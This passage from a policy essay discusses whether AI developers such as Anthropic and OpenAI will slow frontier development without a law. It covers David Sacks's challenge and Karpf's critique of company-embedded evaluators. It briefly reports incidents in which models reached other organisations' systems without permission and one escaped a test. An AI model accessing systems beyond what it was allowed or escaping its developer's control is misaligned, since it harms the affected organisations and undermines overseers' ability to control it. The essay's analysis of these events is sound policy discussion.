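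The security incidents gave these arguments concrete examples. Amodei wrote that every developer should behave as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in their tests. Mascellino notes that such disclosures led directly to the accord's promise that models would not hack other systems.

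Like the ozone hole in 1985, the incidents made an existing warning harder to dismiss. CFCs never damaged DuPont's own plants, but a model that escapes from a test can expose its developer to lawsuits and may show that the developer cannot control its main product. Managers at the AI companies therefore had a selfish reason to slow down as well as a public one.

The two pressures are difficult to separate, because staff cited the incidents and made them better known by speaking out. The timing suggests that together they mattered at least as much as Congress. OpenAI paused after an escape, and Anthropic made concessions after months of criticism from people it had regarded as allies. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and days before the share sale a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

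### The challenge to slow down without a law

On the evening of 12 September, David Sacks, the presidential adviser who later accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

Anthropic has since partly met the challenge. It has delayed training, held back releases and begun a 14-day waiting period, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to impose. Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may get longer. OpenAI has paused once, after an accident. These sacrifices are real but too small to show that either company would accept a large loss.

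In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a different case against trusting the developers. He thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first, since Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

Karpf is most persuasive about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can fine them heavily. An evaluator without that backing depends on the company's goodwill. Karpf also asks who would pay. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check. If they earn the same, the money may have to come from people with a stake in the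 company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

In his second essay, Amodei answers part of this criticism by asking for compulsory evaluators and for tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Until a law passes, though, Anthropic's evaluators have only the powers Anthropic gives them. Karpf adds that the government could hold companies responsible for harm under existing law. Amodei agrees that this liability should remain but thinks it is not enough to make AI safe.

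The companies reply to Sacks that voluntary restraint cannot go very far. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Altman and Brockman also want shared rules, so that cautious developers do not fall behind. A voluntary agreement could also be illegal, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit their output. Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that, for this reason, some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

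This explains well why no company has slowed down by a year, but it does little to excuse delaying smaller steps. A developer doesn't need its competitors' agreement to admit evaluators, publish its risk assessments or wait a few weeks before using a new model. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law. Anthropic is due to decide in January, when the new Congress takes office, whether to extend its training delay.
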